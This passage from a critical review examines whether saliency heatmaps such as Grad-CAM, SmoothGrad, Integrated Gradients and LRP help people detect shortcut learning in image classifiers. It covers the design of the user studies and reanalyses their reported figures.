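| Hits, out of 300 | 240 ($H = 0.80$) | 150 ($H = 0.50$) |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 120 ($F = 0.60$) | 30 ($F = 0.15$) |
| Correct answers, out of 500 | 320 (64%) | 320 (64%) |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | 0.00 + 1.04 = 1.04 |
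| Criterion $c$ | −0.55 | +0.52 |

The groups have the same accuracy, but the grid group is much better at telling used cues from ignored ones. The heatmap group reaches the same accuracy by calling most cues relevant. A developer who could check every suspected cue with little effort might still prefer the heatmap group, which missed only 60 used cues while the grid group missed 150. This is a good reason to report the hit and false-alarm rates as well as $d'$.

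With so few attributes, $d'$ is a very crude measure of one person's performance. Someone who makes no mistakes has $H=1$ and $F=0$, for which $z$ is infinite. A common remedy, used in *Rhythmic Modulation of Visual Perception by Continuous Rhythmic Auditory Stimulation*, is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of trials. The perfect participant then gets a $d'$ of about 2.1. But someone who answers "relevant" for all five attributes gets 0.18 instead of zero, because the correction lowers the rate for the two ignored attributes more than the rate for the three used ones. Having each participant judge several networks would be better, though it takes longer and costs more.

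### Prior beliefs

People asked how a classifier recognises wolves may answer "the muzzle", because that is how they would do it. González and colleagues call this belief bias, psychologists' term for judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. People are more likely to reject a valid argument that ends in "no birds can fly" than an equally valid one that ends in "no cats can fly". In a shortcut experiment, belief bias leads to false alarms for sensible cues and misses for absurd ones, and shortcuts are often absurd. It can also make an explanation look better than it is if participants have already heard of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow.

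González and colleagues measured the effect with a model trained to always answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Without explanations, participants predicted the model's answer only 16% of the time, even though they saw its real answer after every question. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time. With explanations, they predicted the model's answer 69% of the time using simple gradients and 58% using integrated gradients. For an accurate model, the figures were 79% with simple gradients and 84% with integrated gradients. An experiment with only the accurate model would therefore have favoured integrated gradients, even though they were worse at revealing the last-word rule.

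Invented animals such as Peeky and Stretchy avoid most of this problem. Colin and colleagues used real huskies and wolves, but made sure that the classifier was wrong on half of the images shown. A participant who simply named the animal would therefore predict the classifier's answer correctly only half the time.

### The order in which people see things

To rule out the learning effect that weakens the wolf experiment, researchers can give each participant only one condition, as Colin and colleagues did, or vary the order of the conditions.

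The order of good and bad explanations within a session could matter too. In one earlier study, people who saw a system do well at the start came to rely on it too much, but another found no effect of order on trust. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked what a classifier had used to detect the face. The classifier did not exist. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

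In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and the box was correct on 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The average overlap between the participants' boxes and the real faces was 75% or 76% in all three groups. The only clear order effect was that people who had seen many errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult images (an overlap of 19%, against 24% in the other groups).

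In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and were led to believe that the model had been updated in between. The quality of the boxes differed between groups only in the first session. In the second, the groups agreed with the model at nearly the same rate, 61% to 63%. Order effects of this kind therefore seem too small to explain a large difference between explanation methods. However, the participants only had to find a face, which depends much less on what a person has already seen than finding out which cue a network uses.

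### Exclusions, preregistration and sample size

An experiment with paid online workers needs to remove people who didn't understand the task. Sixt and colleagues showed three tutorial videos, each followed by a written summary and multiple-choice questions, and excluded anyone who failed the same test twice. In their main study, they removed 145 people through these tests and other automatic checks, and replaced them until 240 had finished. The results therefore describe people who follow instructions well. All of them also had academic degrees.

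The researchers then read the written justifications and excluded another 48 of the 240 participants for copied answers or serious misunderstandings. This left 71 of 80 people in the sorted-grid group, 62 in the counterfactual group and 59 in the concept group. Exclusions at this stage are riskier, because removing the people whom an explanation confused most can make it look better than it is. The counterfactual and concept groups, which had more elaborate explanations, each lost at least twice as many people as the grid group. Two people judged the justifications independently, which helps, but they agreed only moderately before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It would be safer to report the results with and without the excluded people. Pesenti and colleagues did this for answers given in the last instant before the time limit,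 and their results did not change.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting any data, so that researchers can't choose whichever analysis gives the nicest result. Sixt and colleagues preregistered both of their studies, including the rule about serious misunderstandings, although applying that rule still took judgement. They preregistered comparisons of overall accuracy. They later added comparisons between counterfactual images and the grid on single attributes, and corrected for the number of tests. These later comparisons can suggest what to test next, but they are weaker evidence than the overall ones.

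These studies also need more people. If about 60% of each group judge an attribute correctly and each group has 65 people, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. A study of that size would probably miss an explanation that helped one person in ten to find a shortcut. Colin and colleagues had only about 30 people per condition, though each person made 21 predictions. Pesenti and colleagues used simulations to choose their sample size, and calculated that 330 people judging 40 images each would give an 82% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect.

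### How much could an explanation help?

Even a large, careful experiment can find no benefit because there was little left to gain. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the room for improvement in advance. They describe a task by an unknown state $s$ (for instance, whether a network has a shortcut), the possible actions $a$ and a score $u(a,s)$. They then compare two ideal decision-makers:

$$R_{\varnothing} = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)], \qquad R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid V = v]\Big]$$

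The first knows only how common each state is, while the second also sees the information $V$ and uses it perfectly. No real person with the same information can be expected to beat $R_V$, so $R_V - R_\varnothing$ is the most the information could add to an ideal guess.

Suppose that half the networks in an experiment have a shortcut and participants get one point for each correct verdict. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. If someone who made perfect use of everything on the screen would score 0.9, that information can raise the average by at most 0.4. If participants already score 0.8 without explanations, an explanation can add at most 0.1, and one that raises their score to 0.85 provides half the possible improvement.

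Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to an earlier study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. The measured effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the researchers argue that the calculation would have predicted this before the study.

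They also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both, though it may help people, who don't extract everything from what they see. But the proof treats the model as fixed, and in a shortcut experiment the model is the unknown. A heatmap computed from a network's weights can contain information about the network that a few pictures and predictions don't, so the bound has to include the explanation.

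One of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations is closer to this case. A language model standing in for people was given a list of features active inside another language model and had to judge whether that model had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, so the judge missed most of the available benefit.

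The bound is harder to calculate for images. Almost every picture is unique, so a program can memorise the right answer for each one, and the ideal decision-maker then looks perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and checking the result on data held back from the calculation, but the grouping can lose information. If it put cubic and round animals together, the calculated bound would leave out anything the decision-maker could learn about the network from their shape.

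## Do heatmaps let people recognise a shortcut?

Experiments on heatmaps have found effects ranging from a large benefit to an apparent harm. The experiments used different networks, tasks, participants and types of heatmap. Heatmaps can be calculated in several ways, which can produce very different pictures for the same network and photograph.

### How programs calculate heatmaps

A plain gradient map marks the pixels where a tiny change would move the class score the most, and it usually looks speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, blame the gradient, which can swing sharply between two pictures that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to average. The program makes $n$ copies of the picture $x$, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

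$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the plain gradient map for class $c$ and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues had no answer key, so they judged the maps by eye. The maps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. One of their criteria was that the highlights should fall on the object and not on the background, which a correct map of the wolf classifier would not meet.

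Smoothing doesn't help when the gradient is zero for something that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, once a picture contains enough snow to make the classifier certain, slightly more or less might make no difference, and the snow would stay dark on the gradient map.

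Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline picture $x'$, usually a black one, fades it gradually into the real picture $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way. Pixel $i$ gets the attribution

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the class. In the small example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. This works in general, because the attributions of all the pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

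With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel's attribution is zero no matter how the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues point out that such a map could never highlight a black ball on a white background. It would also fail to highlight a shortcut made of black pixels.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. The program weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its cells. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the photograph. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the resulting map as coarse. Because the grids are small, the map shows a soft patch of colour over a region and no fine lines.

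Occlusion slides a blank square across the picture and records how far the class score falls at each position. It needs no gradients, but it replaces part of the picture with a filler, so it shares LIME's difficulty in choosing one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output and passes it backwards through the layers. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, keeping the total constant from layer to layer (*Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons*, 2025). One common rule for this division preserves the total by giving contributions that supported the output a weight of 2 and those that opposed it a weight of −1. The map then shows support in red and opposition in blue.

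Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network is built as well as on what it does. Two networks that give identical outputs for every possible picture can get different LRP maps, so a difference between two networks' maps need not mean that the networks behave differently.

### Ten dog breeds on ten backgrounds

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues tested both the heatmaps and the people who read them, but used a different network for each test.

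For the heatmaps, they used the network that had learned birds against the sky and dogs against bamboo. They made an ideal heatmap for each picture, with all the weight on the background, and compared it with the real heatmaps from 15 methods. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods averaged between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise scored about 0.000003. The other two methods were variants of SmoothGrad, one using the square of the average and one using the variance instead of the average, and scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

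A second comparison used a more lenient target than an evenly bright background. This target was the heatmap that the same method produced for the empty background, with the animal's area blanked out. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do identify the shortcut.

The lenient scores are less impressive than they look. The variance map had the highest, 0.98, after scoring 0.08 against the evenly bright background. The variance is probably close to zero for most pixels, which would make both of the maps being compared almost black and therefore very similar. A person reading such a map might not see a lit-up background. The other thirteen methods' scores on the strict test are better evidence, but a network trained without the shortcut would have been a more useful comparison than random noise.

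The test with people used a network trained to recognise ten breeds of dog, each shown against its own background. Chihuahuas always had a blue sky behind them, for example, and Great Pyrenees had snow. The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They played the part of a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of four breeds at a time, with the network's label and a heatmap for each, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the network was for customers. They also rated a normal network and three with defects other than the shortcut, such as one trained on random labels.

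| Heatmap | Normal network, median (mean) | Network with shortcut, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

With the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, people rated the network with the shortcut at least a point and a half below the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. Ratings of the network with the shortcut varied widely, and some people would have sold it. The network trained on random labels got much lower ratings, with medians of 1 or 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were unsure about the shortcut and did not firmly reject the network that used it.

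Participants also gave a reason, either from a list of four or in their own words. For the network with the shortcut, most participants chose the answer that the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, and this was so with every type of heatmap. For the other defective networks, most people cited wrong labels. According to the study's summary, people relied mainly on the predictions and not on the heatmaps. That is true of the networks whose labels were visibly wrong, but not of the network with the shortcut, for which people did refer to the heatmaps. The photographs in this condition had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the labels would rarely have been wrong.

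This is weak evidence that heatmaps work, though I would not call it a failure of heatmaps. A person can tick "not the part I expected" because the map looks like static, without realising that the network uses the background. Most people shown Integrated Gradients maps ticked it too, and their ratings didn't fall. No group rated the networks from photographs and labels alone. Even without a heatmap, an attentive person might have noticed that every Chihuahua was in front of a blue sky.

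The mask test also can't explain the hesitation, because it concerned the heatmaps of the bird and dog network. The participants may have had less clear maps, or misread clear ones. They may also have seen the shortcut and accepted it, like the participants in the pilot by Sixt and colleagues.

### Predicting the wolf classifier

The best result for heatmaps comes from Colin and colleagues, who went back to the wolves and huskies with the same kind of network as in 2016. In symbols, their Utility score after $K$ pictures is

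$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for a new picture $x$, while $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ are the guesses of people who studied the pictures with and without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall Utility combines the three rounds and is very close to the average of their ratios.

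The participants were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first practised on pictures of cats how to infer a classifier's rule from explanations, and the researchers removed anyone who failed the practice, a quiz on the instructions or a check during the test. That left 242 people in eight groups. The pictures from the current round stayed available during the test, so that nobody had to rely on memory. These are the percentages of the classifier's predictions that people guessed correctly:

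| What people saw while studying | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures and predictions only | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
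| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, more than half the gap between the no-explanation group and a perfect score. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also significantly improved accuracy, but the other three methods did not. Since the uninformative map didn't help, the benefit can't have come just from having something to look at.

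Colin and colleagues infer from the score of 0.95 that a wrong explanation is worse than none. But the groups had only about 30 people each and differed by three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

People in this experiment predicted the classifier's output, but nobody asked them to name the snow. This matters less than it would with a weak shortcut, because going by the animal would give a score of about 50%, and it's hard to see how people could reach 84% without noticing the background in some form. However, they had just practised inferring rules from heatmaps, and the instructions asked them to work out what made the AI choose one animal over the other. As in 2016, there was no second classifier without the shortcut, so the experiment couldn't test for false alarms.

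### Leaves, foxes and the limits of "where"

Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment with two other classifiers. One distinguished the leaves of two plant families. They chose families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape, and the network seemed to rely on either the edge of the leaf or its veins. People without explanations guessed 75% of its predictions on average. Seeing the plain gradient or SmoothGrad raised this to about 85%, a Utility of 1.13. Integrated Gradients had a Utility of 1.11, and all three methods were significantly better than no explanation. Grad-CAM and occlusion each scored 1.10, which was not significantly better.

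Because Utility is a ratio, the leaf scores look lower than they should next to the wolf scores. Perfect predictions would have scored 1.33 on the leaves and about 1.62 on the wolves. The best heatmaps closed roughly 40% of the gap to a perfect score on the leaves and 54% on the wolves.

The plain gradient was one of the two weakest methods on the wolves and one of the two best on the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the cue explains the difference. A gradient map shows thin veins clearly but breaks a snowy field into scattered specks, which people may not recognise as a single thing. Grad-CAM covers the field with a soft patch but blurs the veins. This explanation is sensible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, people need to know roughly how large a shortcut is before choosing a method to find it.

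The other classifier was a standard network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. People had to predict whether it would label a photograph "kit fox" or "red fox". The heatmaps did not help them, and the eight groups did not differ significantly. Utility ranged from 0.90 for Grad-CAM to 1.00 for the plain gradient.

Colin and colleagues tested three possible explanations for why the fox dataset differed from the other two. The one that fit was how alike the marked regions of the two classes looked. They cut out the most highlighted patches for each class and compared them with a program that imitates human judgements of similarity. Patches from two foxes look much the same, whereas patches of snow and grass look very different. They found no sign that the fox heatmaps were less faithful, in the sense that deleting the marked pixels had less effect on the network's score. On the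 other two datasets, the more faithful methods were, if anything, less useful to people. The complexity of the maps, measured by how well an image file of the map compresses, didn't distinguish the fox dataset either.

They conclude that a heatmap shows which part of an image the network uses, but not which feature of that part it responds to. If the map marks the ears, the viewer can't tell whether the network is responding to their pointed shape or their narrow base. The problem hardly arises with snow, because anyone who looks at the marked area sees at once what is special about it.

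The argument is convincing, but the measurements support it less well than Colin and colleagues suggest. They propose that heatmaps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. On the foxes, similarity ranged from 0.378 to 0.41 across methods. Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly higher than any method on the foxes, yet it helped people significantly. The correlation also uses six methods on three datasets, but all six scores for a dataset share the same network and pictures, so it is more or less a comparison of three cases.

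The fox network also had no planted cue, unlike the wolf network, and nobody knows what it relies on. The researchers chose the two fox species because the network often confuses them. If its mistakes follow no simple rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures, any explanation would have failed.

Fel, one of the researchers on the fox experiment, argues in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that heatmaps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. Fel turns to methods that extract concepts from the network to show "what" it sees.

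### Horses, cats and faces

An earlier experiment also used a network with no planted shortcut. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect the cat or the horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar pictures. The network had got six of these right, missed the animal in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half of the participants saw LRP heatmaps for the 12 pictures, but nobody saw one for the photograph they were judging. Participants were paid £8, plus £0.50 for each correct answer.

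The group with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly and the group without them 55.1%, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.045). Both groups overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right on 67.3% of these photographs when it was right on 42.9%. They correctly predicted 79.4% of the correct detections but fewer than half of the errors. The heatmaps for missed animals were often nearly empty, since LRP can only mark evidence that is present.

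The study also asked people which features the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted the answers into features that a heatmap could mark on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, and general attributes, such as colour, lighting and background. Features that a heatmap could mark made up 83.9% of the answers with heatmaps and 54.6% without. For horses, people who had seen heatmaps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often.

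So heatmaps strongly affect what people think a network uses. The experiment can't show whether they were right, because nobody had measured what this network relied on. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that the maps may lead people to neglect things like colour and contrast, which don't belong to any particular pixel. The percentages can't confirm this, because they are shares of all the features people listed. If a person adds "legs" and "tail", the share for colour falls even if the person still believes colour matters.

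Learning that the network looks at legs also doesn't tell people what it will do with the next horse, whose legs may be bent or half hidden. *FaceX* (2024) similarly argues that a heatmap explains one decision but leaves the model's overall behaviour hard to assess. The test itself may also explain part of the weak result. *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022) argues that simple right-or-wrong answers are prone to lucky guesses and may have hidden real effects in studies of heatmaps. This is a reasonable concern here, since each person made 14 yes-or-no predictions.

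Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, planted a bias and got the worst result for heatmaps. They trained face-recognition networks on synthetic faces. The fair network's training data was balanced. One biased network's data contained light-skinned faces only in frontal pose, and the other's contained dark-skinned faces only in frontal pose. Forty participants each made 32 comparisons between LRP maps from different networks.

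When people compared the fair network with the one that had the bias for dark-skinned faces, they favoured the fair one 52.8% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.36). When they compared it with the network that had the bias for light-skinned faces, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). People's confidence had no consistent relation to which network was fair.

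The second figure suggests that something in the maps drew people towards the biased network. Perhaps its maps looked tidier, but that is a guess. The p-value probably makes the effect look more certain than it is, because a binomial test treats each choice as independent and the same 40 people made all of them. A few participants who consistently preferred one style of map could account for much of the eight points. Even the more favourable pairing gives no sign that people recognised the bias. The objection by Sundararajan and colleagues also applies to this comparison, since LRP maps from two networks can differ for reasons unrelated to behaviour.

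### Does the shortcut need a place of its own?

The shortcut's location might explain why the experiments' results differ. Snow lies next to the wolf, so a heatmap can highlight it. Skin colour and pose take up the same pixels as the face, so heatmaps of a biased network and a fair one may both just highlight the face. The animals in Two4Two have this spatial overlap by design.

| Experiment | Cue | Its own place in the picture? | Result with heatmaps |
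|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, wolves | Snowy or grassy background | Yes | Up to 21 points better at prediction |
| Colin and colleagues, leaves | Probably leaf edge or veins | Thin lines within the leaf | Up to 10 points better |
| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Unknown | Unknown | No benefit |
| Adebayo and colleagues, dog breeds | Background | Yes | Lower ratings than a normal network with two of three methods |
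| Alqaraawi and colleagues, cats and horses | Unknown | Unknown | About 6 points better |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, faces | Skin colour tied to pose | No | No better than guessing, or worse |

There is a good argument for this idea even without an experiment, because a heatmap has only one number for each pixel. One network might call an animal a Stretchy because it is red, and another because its blocks are round. Both have to read the animal's pixels, and a coarse method like Grad-CAM would highlight the animal in either case. The viewer couldn't tell the two networks apart from these heatmaps, however carefully they looked. A finer method might highlight surfaces for the first network and outlines for the second, but the viewer would have to know that this means one uses colour and the other uses shape.

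Overlap between the heatmap and the object may even make a bad network look good. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, people tend to infer that an AI is correct when the map highlights informative areas. A network that recognises huskies by the colour of their fur would get a heatmap centred on the dog. An automatic check could miss this shortcut too. A common check, described in *Towards Fairness for the Right Reasons*, divides the relevance inside a box around the object by the relevance outside it. This would detect a network that relies on snow in the background, but would give a high score to one that relies on fur colour.

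The leaf results also fit this idea if "place" can mean an area as small as a vein. Veins lie within the leaf but occupy their own pixels, and the methods that helped significantly were those that can draw thin lines.

But overlap can't be the whole explanation. The wolf classifier relied on the background throughout, yet Utility ranged from 1.06 to 1.34 depending on the method. In the experiment with dog breeds, the background occupied a separate part of the image, but people who saw Integrated Gradients rated the network with the shortcut no lower than the normal one. The same review cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2018) in which heatmaps did not always let people recognise whether a network was relying on a caption in the image, even though a caption is about as easy to point at as any cue. A shortcut therefore seems to show up more readily when it occupies a separate part of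 the image, but the heatmap must also be legible, and the viewer must draw the right conclusion from it.

The human evidence for the overlap idea comes mainly from comparing the wolf experiment with the face experiment, which differ in nearly every respect. They used different heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and LRP. In one, people predicted outputs after a practice session, while in the other they chose between two networks. Snow is also a much more familiar clue than a link between skin colour and pose. Any of these differences could have produced the different results.

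None of the studies here varied the place of the cue and kept the rest the same. Two4Two would make this fairly easy. Researchers could train one network whose shortcut is the colour of the animal and another whose shortcut is the colour of a patch beside it. The patch should be about as large as the animal, because a whole coloured background would be easier to notice with or without a heatmap. They would adjust the data until changing the colour flipped the same share of predictions in both networks. Then they would show each network to one group with heatmaps and one group without, and ask all four groups whether colour matters. If $A$ is the share of correct answers in a group, the quantity of interest is

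$$D = \big(A^{\text{patch}}_{\text{heatmap}} - A^{\text{patch}}_{\text{plain}}\big) - \big(A^{\text{animal}}_{\text{heatmap}} - A^{\text{animal}}_{\text{plain}}\big)$$

If the overlap idea is right, $D$ should be clearly positive. Because $D$ combines four groups, estimating it takes more people than comparing two. With 65 people in each group and about 60% correct answers, its margin of error would be 24 percentage points, which is larger than the benefit of Grad-CAM on the wolves. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 370 people per group.

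## Must the user already suspect the shortcut?

Outside experiments, people aren't given a list of cues to judge, so Adebayo and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis on knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears on some of the X-rays. The engineer doesn't know about the tag and has to judge from explanations whether the network is fit for use in a hospital.

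*Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) describes two options for a user who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. One is to list possible shortcuts and test the network for each, which only works if the real one is on the list. The other is to look at explanations for ordinary images, without the tag, and hope that something in the explanations looks wrong.

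The engineer could also happen to see a tagged X-ray whose heatmap highlights the tag. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that Lapuschkin and colleagues, who described the tag on the horse pictures, did not need to suspect a particular shortcut in advance. They grouped similar heatmaps and looked for recurring strategies. Not knowing the shortcut and having no images that contain it are therefore separate problems, and the engineer in the example has both. With access to the training data, the engineer would have plenty of tagged images, because every training image of one class carries the tag.

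### Three comparisons of heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues compared "spurious" networks, which rely on a planted tag, stripes or a blurred background, with "normal" networks, which ignore all three signals. Let $E_s$ be the heatmap from a spurious network and $E_n$ the heatmap from a normal one. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x^{+c}$ the same image with the signal added, and $g$ an ideal heatmap that marks the signal and nothing else. With $\mathrm{sim}$ for the similarity of two maps, the three measures are

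$$\begin{aligned}
\text{known-signal detection} &= \mathrm{sim}\big(E_s(x^{+c}),\ g\big)\\
\text{cause for concern} &= \mathrm{sim}\big(E_s(x),\ E_n(x)\big)\\
\text{false alarm} &= \mathrm{sim}\big(E_n(x^{+c}),\ E_s(x^{+c})\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Known-signal detection should be high, since the heatmap of a tagged image should mark the tag if the network relies on it. Cause for concern should be low, despite its name. A high value means that a spurious network's heatmaps of ordinary images look just like a normal network's, so the engineer gets no warning. False alarm should also be low. A high value means that a normal network's heatmaps of tagged images look like a spurious network's, so the engineer may wrongly conclude that the normal network uses the tag.

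The researchers measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), as in their earlier study with birds and dogs. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

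| Measure and signal | Good result | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection, tag | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection, blur | High | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | Low | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
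| False alarm, blur | Low | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects. They find that heatmaps fail for the blur, which they call a non-visible signal, even when the user suspects it.

The values for the tag are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers also compared the normal network's heatmaps of tagged images with the ideal map. These should score much lower than the spurious network's heatmaps, because the normal network ignores the tag. On the hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for the spurious network and 0.46 for the normal one, a clear difference. The plain gradient's scores were closer, at 0.65 and 0.56. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one, so the heatmaps of the network that ignored the tag were closer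 to the ideal map.

Adebayo and colleagues take the normal networks' scores to mean that the heatmaps mark the tag even if the network doesn't use it. The tag's small size could also explain the scores. Its ideal map is almost entirely black, so any heatmap with large dark areas will resemble it to some extent. A blurred background covers much more of the picture, so its ideal map is mostly bright and a speckled heatmap will resemble it less. The gap between 0.65 for the tag and 0.21 for the blur may therefore partly reflect the size of the signal and not just its visibility.

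The appendix also contains a second set of figures for the hand X-rays, which seems to measure known-signal detection under another name. For the tag, it roughly agrees with the first set. For the blur, it gives 0.70, 0.84, 0.49 and 0.92 instead of 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.13. If both sets measure the same thing, at least one is wrong. Using the higher figures would remove the contrast between tag and blur for most methods.

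Users will probably still struggle to detect the blur shortcut, because a heatmap can highlight the background without showing that the network relies on its blurriness.

### Would two sound networks look any more alike?

On Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, the cause-for-concern values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity. The spurious network's heatmaps of untagged hands therefore look quite different from the normal network's, which is a good result by the measure's definition. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the heatmaps give no sign of an unknown tag. The values for the blur are even lower, which, taken at face value, would mean that heatmaps of ordinary images reveal the blur better than the tag, although the blur is the harder of the two to detect when the user suspects it.

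These values are hard to interpret without a baseline, because two networks that start from different random weights produce different heatmaps even if neither uses a shortcut. A similarity of 0.37 is a strong warning if two normal networks typically have a similarity of 0.8, but if 0.37 is typical for them too, the shortcut has made no visible difference. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have compared the normal ones with each other without further training. But the appendix reports only averages over the five, and Adebayo's thesis repeats the main figures without this comparison.

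Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, made such a comparison for chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They trained two networks of the same design to detect a collapsed lung and another two to detect pneumonia, without planting a shortcut in any of them. The similarity between the two networks' SmoothGrad maps averaged only 0.176 for the collapsed lung and 0.270 for pneumonia. The similarity between their plain gradient maps and between their Integrated Gradients maps was also below 0.5 on both tasks.

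These figures come from different images and networks than those in the tag experiment, so the two sets can't be compared directly, but they make a similarity of 0.37 look unremarkable. Adebayo and colleagues are probably right that heatmaps of ordinary images give no useful warning. Their measure was meant to detect whether heatmaps from spurious and normal networks look alike, but the problem seems instead to be that heatmaps from any two networks may differ so much that a viewer can learn little from a difference. In any case, the engineer has only one network and no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

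Guided backpropagation is the exception, with a cause-for-concern value of 0.75. Adebayo's thesis reports that the method's maps barely change on some image tasks when random numbers replace the weights in the network's higher layers. A method this insensitive to what the network has learned will give similar maps for two different networks.

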